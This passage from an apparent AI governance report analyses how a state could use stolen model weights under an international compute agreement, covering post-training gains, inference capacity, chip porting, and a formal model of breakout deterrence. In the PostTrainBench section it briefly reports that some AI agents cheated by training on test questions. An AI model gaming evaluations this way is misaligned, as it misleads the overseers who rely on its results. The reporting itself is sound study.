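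### Compute-equivalent gain

Post-training can be worth far more than the FLOP it uses. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured this in a way that allows a direct comparison with the head start from a theft. Suppose a developer trains a model with C FLOP and then applies an enhancement, such as fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or a better way of prompting. If a model without the enhancement would have needed C′ FLOP to perform equally well, then

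compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Many of the estimates are lower bounds because they come from published results, not new experiments. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. On those questions, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

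| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
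| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent.

Each gain is specific to the test used to measure it, as the InstructGPT row shows. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark is worth less than five times the training compute, because extra compute improves a model at nearly everything. They could not tell how large a gain several enhancements would give together, or how the gains change as models grow.

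Applying these 2023 figures to a theft in 2026 would count the same improvements twice. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning, tool use and instruction following into their models, so the thief already gets them with the weights. Only an enhancement that the victim has not applied adds to the head start, but such an enhancement could matter a lot. Suppose the forbidden level is ten times the stolen model's effective compute, and the thief finds an enhancement worth a factor of 5 on the forbidden ability. The thief then has to double the model's effective compute instead of multiplying it by ten. In the example with 5 million H100e, that takes about three months of continued pretraining, compared with 28.5 months for a new model.

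### What reinforcement learning costs now

Post-training at the leading companies now takes substantial compute. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, and rounded estimates put R1's total at 4×10^24 FLOP and V3's at 3×10^24. The difference is very roughly 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the compute used for pretraining. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing company Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that Composer 1.5 took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Nathan Lambert (2026) warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for people with modest resources, as pretraining had by early 2023.

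Reinforcement learning is expensive partly because a model may write thousands of tokens in one attempt and learn only from whether the answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how companies turned to reinforcement learning once larger pretraining runs stopped bringing much progress. A reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, argues that data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. It also agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task by producing more output, doing so is often cheaper than more training. A thief can use stolen weights this way without a training run that inspectors could find.

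How much a thief gets from a given amount of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, the share of puzzles a model solved followed

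score = R + B × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R is the score at a reference amount, C_ref. Every tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, B. Models with more pretraining had both a higher score and a larger B, and a language model with a billion weights, trained on mathematics, showed the same pattern. If this carries over to models thousands of times larger, a thief gets more from each FLOP of post-training on a stolen leading model than on a free one.

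The logarithm also limits what a small run can add. If the victim has already spent 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for programming, another 10^23 raises log₁₀ C by only 0.0004 and hardly changes the score. If the victim spent only 10^20 on some other skill, the same 10^23 raises log₁₀ C by about 3. A small hidden run is therefore most useful for abilities the victim neglected or deliberately left out. This assumes each skill has its own curve, which is a simplification because training on one skill often helps with others.

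A model's existing ability also matters, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as stalling when early successes are rare and then improving quickly. Training on worked solutions has no such delay. A leading model would already be past the stall on many tasks that a weaker one can't begin to learn through reinforcement learning.

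Nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities post-training will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined eighteen post-training runs on two base models, each with 1.5 billion weights, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Separate runs on the same base model tended to improve the same difficult problems, but the gains correlated only weakly (0.25) between the two base models. Signals available before training, such as how often the base model already solved a problem, explained only 24 to 30 percent of the predictable variation in gains. An inspector who tested a model before post-training would therefore have a poor idea of what a small run could add, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on one model may not hold for another.

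Results on larger models are mixed. Paper Instruments, a company that trains models for office work, applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the open model GLM-5.3 Flash and gained a modest average of 4.1 points on six benchmarks. Its *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) also reports that the trained model beat Claude Fable 5, a leading model, on an internal test at about a sixtieth of the cost per task. That success is narrow because it comes from a single test, the company's own.

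The AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open model Inkling to comply with harmful requests. According to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 468*, the altered versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. The company was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because removing refusals gives access to what a model already knows without teaching it anything. A stolen leading model could already know enough to be dangerous.

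### PostTrainBench

A thief who has the weights but not the victim's recipe has to work out its own post-training, and AI agents are getting better at doing this without help. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it. Each agent gets an open base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100, internet access and ten hours. It has to find training data and write the code to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to health advice. The final score is an average across four base models and all seven benchmarks, with harder benchmarks counting for more.

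| Who did the post-training | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but with solved examples in the prompt | | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 41.8% |
| Locus, a research system running Opus 5 | August 2026 | 44.7% |
| TrainExplorer, a research system running the open model GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 39.0% |
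| The companies that made the base models | | 51.1% |

The agents have closed most of the gap within a year. Locus, from the startup Intology, gained more than ten points over Opus 5 working alone. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports that its agent gained seven points over GLM-5.2 working alone. The agent draws strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and changes one part of the training at a time, so it can tell which changes helped. The models it trained scored 92 percent on function calling, a test of whether a model can use software tools correctly, compared with 85 percent for the official models.

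These runs use very little compute. An H100 at its full 16-bit speed performs about 3.6×10^19 operations in ten hours, roughly 1/2,800 of the draft agreement's limit on post-training. Intology also let Locus use more than 4,000 H100-hours, and Clark reports that Locus then beat Alibaba's own post-trained release of Qwen3-1.7B across the set of benchmarks. Even that comes to about 1.4×10^22 operations at full speed, and real runs reach only a fraction of that speed.

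The scores overstate what a thief could gain on a finished leading model. Much of the early improvement comes from teaching a base model to answer in the right format, and solved examples in the prompt alone raise the score from 7.5 to 18.1. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily. Each agent also trains its model for a single test, while the official models have to do well on many kinds of tasks. Some agents cheated, and a judge model flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs for training on test questions or closely related material. Flagged runs counted as no improvement.

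The benchmark is more relevant to a thief who takes a pretrained model before its post-training, or who wants to add one narrow skill. Such a thief could now give agents much of the work that might once have required a team of specialists. If the thief has also stolen a leading model, that model would be among the best agents available.

### The draft agreement's limit on post-training

The draft agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, including continued pretraining. Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer could use only techniques on an official list. Nobody can recall the open models already above the 10^24 cap, but Scher and colleagues think it is feasible to stop people from changing them much.

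Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft allows outside declared facilities, would take 73 days to reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP, provided the model fits in their memory. This assumes a combined speed of 1.58×10^16 operations a second, as used earlier for the draft's other thresholds. Reinforcement learning takes longer because chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their rated 16-bit speed during reinforcement learning.

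| Chips | Time to 10^23 FLOP, on the draft's assumptions | Time at Epoch AI's rates for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 10 weeks | 1 to 4 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 28 hours | 6 to 23 days |
| 500,000 H100e | 3.4 minutes | 17 to 67 minutes |

The last row shows that the limit is no obstacle for a covert project with half a million chips. No developer would organize a three-minute run across that many chips, but the project could perform 13,000 such runs in a month. The limit slows down only violators with very few chips, and it depends entirely on inspectors finding the larger ones.

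Even at 16 chips, the limit leaves room for a lot of training. At six operations per weight per token, training a model of DeepSeek-R1's size on 4 billion tokens of good worked answers takes about 9×10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount that requires a report. The same training on a model that used a trillion weights per token would take 2.4×10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the limit. DeepSeek's own post-training of V3, at roughly 10^24 FLOP, would be far over it. The limit would therefore stop a violator from repeating that work but not from training on the results.

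Some improvements fall outside the limit. Prompting a model to reason step by step uses no training FLOP, and the draft explicitly excludes prompting from the methods it restricts. Generating attempts for a model to learn from doesn't change any weights either. If a violator did this separately in a declared data center, it could look like ordinary use of a model, and only the short training step would have to stay hidden. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's weights, but negotiators would still need to settle whether this includes generating the attempts and whether several runs on the same weights count as one.

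The limit of 10^23 FLOP would be much stricter, relative to the starting model's training compute, if that model were a stolen leading one. It equals about 3 percent of the FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.002 percent of the 5×10^27 FLOP used to train the stolen model in the example. If post-training takes 1 percent of a model's original training compute, the typical upper end found by Davidson and colleagues, the thief would need 5×10^25 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Even at 0.01 percent, the thief would need five times the limit. Post-training within the limit would probably do little to broadly improve a model that the victim has already trained heavily.

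The main danger, which that comparison leaves out, is how close the stolen model already is to the forbidden level. Scher and colleagues chose their limit to restrict how far anyone could push the open models of 2025. A theft could cover most of the distance from those models to the forbidden level at once. If the stolen model lacks only one skill that would make it dangerous, a run well under 10^23 FLOP might supply it, and the evidence that strong models learn faster makes this more likely. Negotiators could lower the limit to 10^21 FLOP, but 16 H100s would reach that in under 18 hours, and inspectors would still struggle to find a cluster that small.

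If the stolen model is dangerous without further training, limiting post-training doesn't help. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, and that this would require more invasive measures than their draft contains.

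## Chips, know-how and hardware needed to use a stolen model

Effective compute measures the work of making a model and excludes inference, the work of running it. Training happens once, but inference uses chips every time the model answers a question, so a thief's chip supply limits what they can do with stolen weights. Two countries with the same weights have the same effective compute, but if one has a hundred times as many chips, it can run about a hundred times as many copies of the model.

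### How many copies a chip stock can run

A model first reads the question and any accompanying documents, and the chips can process all of that text at once. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch weights from memory again for every new token. In both phases, a token takes about two operations for each weight in use, a multiplication and an addition. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights per token, so writing 1,000 tokens takes about 7.4×10^13 FLOP. The model could write 40 billion such answers before inference used as many operations as training did.

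Chips generate text more slowly than a count of operations suggests, because they spend much of the time waiting for memory. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives measured speeds. The team, which develops open software for running AI models, used twelve servers with eight H100s each. A server that only generated text produced 22,300 tokens a second, about a tenth of what the chips' rated 8-bit speed would allow. A server that only read input processed 52,300 tokens a second.

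Suppose each copy of the model writes 20 tokens a second, which is about 15 English words and faster than people read. It also reads two tokens for every token it writes. One server can then write for 1,115 copies. Those copies read 44,600 tokens a second, which takes up 85 percent of a second server. The 1,115 copies therefore run on 14.8 H100s, or 75 copies per chip.

| Chip stock | Copies of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | Copies of a model ten times as large |
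|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 280 | Too large for the chips' memory |
| 1,000 H100s | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| 500,000 H100s | 38 million | 3.8 million |
| 2.6 million (China's official stock) | 200 million | 20 million |
| 30 million (estimated American stock) | 2.3 billion | 230 million |

Sixteen H100s, the most the draft agreement would allow outside declared facilities, run fewer copies per chip than a large cluster does. LMSYS reached its high speeds by spreading the model over as many as 72 chips. When the team divided its H100s into groups of 16, each chip generated output only a fifth as fast and processed input up to 3.3 times more slowly. The disadvantage of holding few chips is therefore larger than the difference in chip count.

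The table is probably too generous, because LMSYS measured reading and writing separately, each as if the other phase had unlimited resources. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a test on a model of the same size, with questions of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Its best result was 1,376 tokens a second per chip, of which about 150 were written and the rest read. For that mix, LMSYS's speeds would imply about 630 written tokens a second per chip, four times as many.

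The number of copies also depends on how fast each one has to work. In the SemiAnalysis test, an H100 serving every user at 50 tokens a second processes only 74 tokens a second in total, of which about eight are output. One copy then occupies six chips, so 500,000 H100s run about 82,000 fast copies, compared with the 38 million slow ones in the table.

H100-equivalents are a poor unit for inference as well. On the same test, Nvidia's newer B300 delivered 1,779 tokens a second, 24 times as many as the H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*. Its rated 8-bit speed is only two to three times the H100's. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ severalfold in how many copies of the model they can run. Better software also increases the number of copies without new chips. Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems produced up to 2.7 times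 as many DeepSeek-R1 tokens as the same hardware had six months earlier.

More chips can also produce better answers from the same weights. In 2023 measurements by Davidson and colleagues, having a trained checker choose among 100 answers took 200 times as much inference compute. On a math benchmark, it improved performance as much as using more than 26 times the training compute. If two holders have the same weights but one has 200 times the chips, that holder can use this method on every question and still answer as many questions as the other does without it. On that benchmark, its copy would perform like a model with over 26 times the effective compute. On tasks that don't improve with more reasoning, the extra chips produce more answers but not better ones.

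*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a smaller cluster can usually do the same work as a slightly larger one, given slightly more time. The holder with fewer chips can therefore answer any single question by running the model for longer, so the difference in chips matters most in a race or when there are many questions to answer.

### What a thief with few chips can do

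On these figures, a small group would seem to gain little from stealing a leading model. Uses that would shift power between countries, such as running a large research program, need hundreds of thousands of copies or more. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, and a cluster that size is hard to hide. Selling access to the model wouldn't pay for the chips either. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Banerjee adds that a stolen model is worth little more than a free one if openly released models are only a couple of months behind.

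Some dangerous uses need very little inference, though. A group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon needs good answers to a limited number of questions, and no longer needs the model once it has them. Sixteen H100s running 280 copies of the model would generate about 480 million tokens a day. Renting chips is even cheaper. At SemiAnalysis' prices for the fast service, a billion tokens cost about $4,400 on H100s and $350 on B300s.

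An inspector who saw only the amount of computing couldn't tell uses on this scale from ordinary workloads. *Small models, big threats* (2026) works out the computing needs of ordinary workloads, including a spam filter for a company of 1,000 employees who get 100 emails each. At 100 tokens per email, the filter has to read 10 million tokens, which sixteen H100s could do in about five minutes, even with a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

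How much a thief's chip stock matters depends on what an agreement forbids. If it forbids AI that can improve itself, the thief needs enough chips to run many copies and their experiments, so a small group is no great threat. If it forbids models that can help build weapons, the number of chips hardly matters, and a theft by a small group can be a complete breakout on the day it happens.

The second case is also harder to police, because controlling inference means watching every place where the model runs, while enforcing a cap on training only requires finding large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping the weights in a few secured data centers. A single theft would defeat this approach, and the paper warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build.

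### What the weights file leaves out

A weights file contains large tables of numbers, usually with names and sizes that reveal much of the network's design. People disagree about whether that is enough to run an unreleased model. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant estimated that the work could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the design contains. The participant recalled that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper and a faulty version of the code. But anyone who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too, in which case the extreme estimates no longer apply.

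A thief who works out the model's design still lacks the training recipe. The stolen file doesn't include the training data, the code or the reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program, with an automatic check on the result. Banerjee thinks weights reveal little beyond the design, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents. In that case, a thief might get some of the company's secrets by asking the model.

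The weights file also doesn't record the many ideas a developer tried that didn't work, so a thief who doesn't know which ones failed has to pay to test them again. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for V3's final training run, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, about 90 times as much. That hardware also served other projects, so the ratio overstates what V3's experiments cost, but the final run was clearly a small part of the total cost.

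Both figures come from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on a workshop with 20 experts. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, including methods for running a finished model efficiently. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without any research, whereas a stolen insight comes with no model to run but can be applied to every model the thief trains from then on. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. If a rival had learned the method before its publication, it could have made each of its later models far more usable. The study concludes that some insights are worth more than any single model, which fits the earlier arithmetic on recipes and distant targets.

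Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen insight, though one without them could sell it to someone better equipped. They think the value of insights therefore varies more between thieves than the value of weights does. The difference may be smaller than they suggest, because weights are also worth far more to a thief with half a million chips than to one with sixteen. Some insights give an advantage for a few weeks, until other people discover them independently, while others could give one for years. The study doesn't try to quantify the loss from any particular theft.

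How easily an insight leaks has little to do with its importance. Workshop participants said that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, which is central to the Transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call. *AI 2040*, a slowdown plan that Romeo Dean co-wrote, separates such ideas from progress that is hard to pass on. New network designs and better procedures for adjusting weights spread easily, while huge libraries of reinforcement learning environments, methods that work only at large scale, and models and chips designed to fit each other do not. The plan would have regulators steer companies towards progress that spreads slowly, so that a covert project learns little from what they publish. As with secrecy, though, the better this policy works, the more valuable a stolen weights file becomes.

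Engineers who have trained models on tens of thousands of chips know how to recognize a run that is going wrong and what to try next. Much of this know-how is never written down, and economists and historians of technology call it tacit knowledge. DeepSeek's attempts to train on Chinese chips show how much it matters, even for a company that had its own training recipe and the chipmaker's help.

### Moving a model to different chips

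Any AI chip can multiply the numbers in a weights file, but the software that does so quickly is specific to the chip. Nvidia's chips use a software platform called CUDA, and Huawei's Ascend chips use one called CANN. On either platform, each step of the model's calculation needs a kernel, a small program that engineers tune to the chip's processors and memory. A thief whose chips differ from the victim's has to find or write kernels for those chips.

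DeepSeek's V4 models, which anyone could download from late April 2026, show how long it can take to get a new model running well on different chips. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the largest, V4 Pro, on several kinds of chip. The main open-source programs for running models worked on Nvidia's chips from the first day. AMD's MI355X could also run the model, but at only one or two tokens a second for each user, well below reading speed. AMD's engineers then replaced general-purpose code with specialized kernels and raised the chip's output more than a hundredfold within 26 days.

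Some errors are hard to notice. One of Nvidia's programs was written for models whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro's have 7,168. When a check stopped the program, Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the mismatch, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but produced invalid text. Shan and colleagues found the mistake during their own tests and wrote the fix. A thief working in secret would have to find such errors alone, although it could compare its copy's answers with those of the victim's model if the victim had released it.

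Huawei's chips also ran V4 on the first day, but only after long preparation. DeepSeek had designed the model partly for Ascend, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a year earlier, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day.

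Models of other designs may run less well. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, as a separate and fast-changing codebase. It supports only some of the Nvidia version's features, and these vary by release. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), the smaller V4 model stores most of its weights as 4-bit numbers, and AMD's older MI250 chips lose time unpacking them during the calculation.

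Moving a model to Chinese chips is quickly getting easier, at least for inference. On September 30 DeepSeek released versions of several of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips, and *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes Huawei's software as mature. On December 1 DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its own models on Ascend chips (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted by Firstpost, said that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to optimize software for a chip "from months to weeks". A Chinese thief can now start from tested software and has to write new kernels only for the parts of the stolen model that differ from DeepSeek's designs.

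Training on Chinese chips has been much harder. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* attributes lost money and staff to the push to use Chinese chips, and says the push probably also caused a failed run that delayed V4 by months.

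Chinese chips have been used for post-training first. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had been used to post-train all 1.6 trillion weights of a DeepSeek model (James 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

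Slow connections between chips are part of the difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's link between chips is more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the Ascend 910C, though Huawei has since developed a faster link. Slow connections affect mixture-of-experts models such as V4 most, because the chips have to exchange data in every layer. Shan and colleagues infer from DeepSeek's figures that a simple version of the software would spend nearly half its time in those layers exchanging data.

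In a breakout estimate, moving the stolen model to the thief's hardware adds a delay that hardly depends on how many chips the thief has. In the example, stealing the weights saves 2.9 months on 5 million H100e and 28.5 months on 500,000, so a one-month delay cancels about a third of the first saving but only about 4% of the second. A thief can shorten the delay by practicing on an open model of similar design before the theft. It can also avoid most of the delay by using the same kind of chip as the victim, and smuggled Nvidia chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power. A thief who wants to continue training on Ascend chips would probably face a longer delay and may not succeed at all.

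If the stolen model can do AI research, it gives the thief a one-off head start in effective compute and then shortens the remaining work further every month. Banerjee imagines a company whose internal model speeds up its research fivefold, so a thief could use the same model to speed up its own. At the older trend of 2.83-fold growth a year, five years of progress in one year would multiply algorithmic efficiency by about 180. The speed-up depends on how many copies the thief can run and how many of their ideas it can test, so a thief with few chips would gain much less than fivefold. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists stolen models among the ways in which automated AI research could spread catastrophic capabilities.

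## A formal model of catch-up time during a pause

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a mathematical model called *Agreements Have a Clock* in November 2026. In it, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research, but either could secretly start again. Gan calculates how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level (its catch-up time) and how much monitoring would make the attempt not worthwhile. Gan's inputs include how much a better AI model speeds up research and how far a small chip stock limits that speedup.

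### How the follower closes the gap

Gan measures capability with an index, F, instead of effective compute. At 0, an AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. A country's progress along the index is

speed = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the country's installed compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to research on stronger models. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the compute doubles the speed of research, and a country's research capacity, (x × K)^ε, doubles every year. The function φ(F) is AI's contribution to its own development, which grows tenfold as F rises from 0 to 1. Gan has no separate trend for algorithmic progress. Instead, research produces better software, which speeds up further research. At full speed, the leader's F rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

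The follower starts six months behind, close to the seven-month average lag of Chinese models that Epoch AI measured. It advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader's progress. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, a gap of size G therefore shrinks by a + δG a month, and the follower catches up after

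T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months, where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops. Diffusion does most of the work at first and fades as the gap narrows, which leaves the follower with only its own slow research for the last stretch. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind needs twelve months to catch a stationary leader if diffusion starts out about 3.9 times as fast as its own research.

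In the full version, a grows with the follower's compute and capability. Gan fits δ at 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The main example's catch-up time of 12.0 months is an input to that fit. Gan took it, the lag and the 18 months from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which presents them as judgments.

The model is more informative about how catch-up time changes when the countries differ less. For a follower that learns nothing from the leader, Gan derives

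T(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) × e^(−γd) / κ]

Here d is the number of months since the pause began, L is the follower's lag in months, κ is its research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, ln 2/12. At the start of the pause, a follower with a six-month lag and the leader's compute (κ = 1) needs 4.4 months to catch up. This is less than six because the follower repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

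### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan assigns each country a value for every way the agreement can turn out.

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

The payoffs depend on a few chosen numbers. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control over the rival is worth 4, which the countries split evenly unless one of them succeeds in a breakout. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses.

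Monitoring changes this if inspectors find a secret program while the other side can still respond. Gan calls that period the response window, w. For a breakout by the follower, it is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, the chance that they discover the program within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A leader that learns of a breakout in time restarts, because racing (1.0) beats waiting (0.6), and the violator ends up with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Breaking out stops being worthwhile when

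m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(B − R)/(P − R)]

B is the value of an unanswered breakout, P is the value of a mutual pause, and R is the value of a race. With Gan's numbers, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A window of 12.0 months then requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The required rate is inversely proportional to the window, so the 4.4-month window for the follower with equal compute requires 0.086 findings a month, about 2.7 times as many.

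The agreement must also be worth the cost of monitoring to both countries. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit of m, so neither would accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives the shortest window at which an agreement can work, 6.89 months. The follower with equal compute has a shorter window than this from the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum would be 3.45 months and the same two countries could start an agreement.

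Deterrence in this sense is a low standard. A successful breakout is worth only a little more than cooperation, so inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching the violator in time, and the other 68 percent of breakouts would succeed. Cutting that to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, six times what deterrence requires and about three and a half times what the countries would pay for.

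### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, but the gap between their models stays the same. A follower that breaks out in month 24 has 16 times the compute it had at the start, and its own research is four times as fast.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
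| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the countries would refuse to pay for it. Catch-up time only halves in two years because diffusion, which closes most of the gap, does not speed up when the follower has more chips. An inspection standard fixed at the start can also go out of date. Inspectors who always find a violation within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

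The agreement lasts until month 18.9 if the two countries have equal stakes in a race. If the leader would instead win 55 percent of strategic control, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to break out. Deterring a breakout would then take a window of 8.94 months, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

The leader could cheat too. In the main example Gan simply fixes the leader's window at 12 months, although its chip stock is also growing. The leader is already ahead, so its window has to be the time it would need to build up a decisive lead:

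τ(d) = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

Δ is the size of that lead, in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If Δ is 12, the window is 12 months on the first day, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. It falls to the 6.89-month minimum in month 12.4, which becomes the agreement's last date. Two countries with equal compute and equally good models get the same date, since each would be ahead the moment it cheated.

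### What a theft does to the window

Gan does not consider stolen models. The closest factor in the paper is diffusion. Halving it, as better protection of algorithms might, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12.0 to 14.9 months. The AI Futures Project post that supplied Gan's inputs does discuss theft, and warns that weak security at American companies could let China get new capabilities right after they do.

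Gan's model can represent a theft as a reduction in the initial gap. The figures in the next table come from extending the model in this way and are not results from the paper. They use Gan's fitted values for the main example and assume that the follower steals an AI model at the start of the pause and can use it immediately.

| Best model the follower steals | Catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Last month the agreement holds |
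|---|---|---|---|
| None (six months behind the leader) | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 18.9 |
| Three months behind | 9.0 | 0.042 | 8.4 |
| Two months behind | 7.4 | 0.052 | 2.0 |
| One month behind | 4.8 | 0.079 | Never |
| The leader's best | 0 | No amount is enough | Never |

Stealing a model that halves the lag saves the follower only three of the twelve months, because diffusion would have closed that part of the gap quickly anyway. The last month of lag takes 4.8 months to close. A follower that learns a lot from the leader therefore gains a great deal from stealing the newest model but little from stealing an old one.

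A theft is more damaging if nobody notices it. Inspectors who believe the window is 12.0 months would make 0.032 findings a month. If the follower has secretly stolen a model one month behind the leader's, the inspectors' chance of catching a breakout in time is 14 percent instead of 32 percent. Breaking out is then worth 2.9 to the follower, compared with 2.5 for complying.

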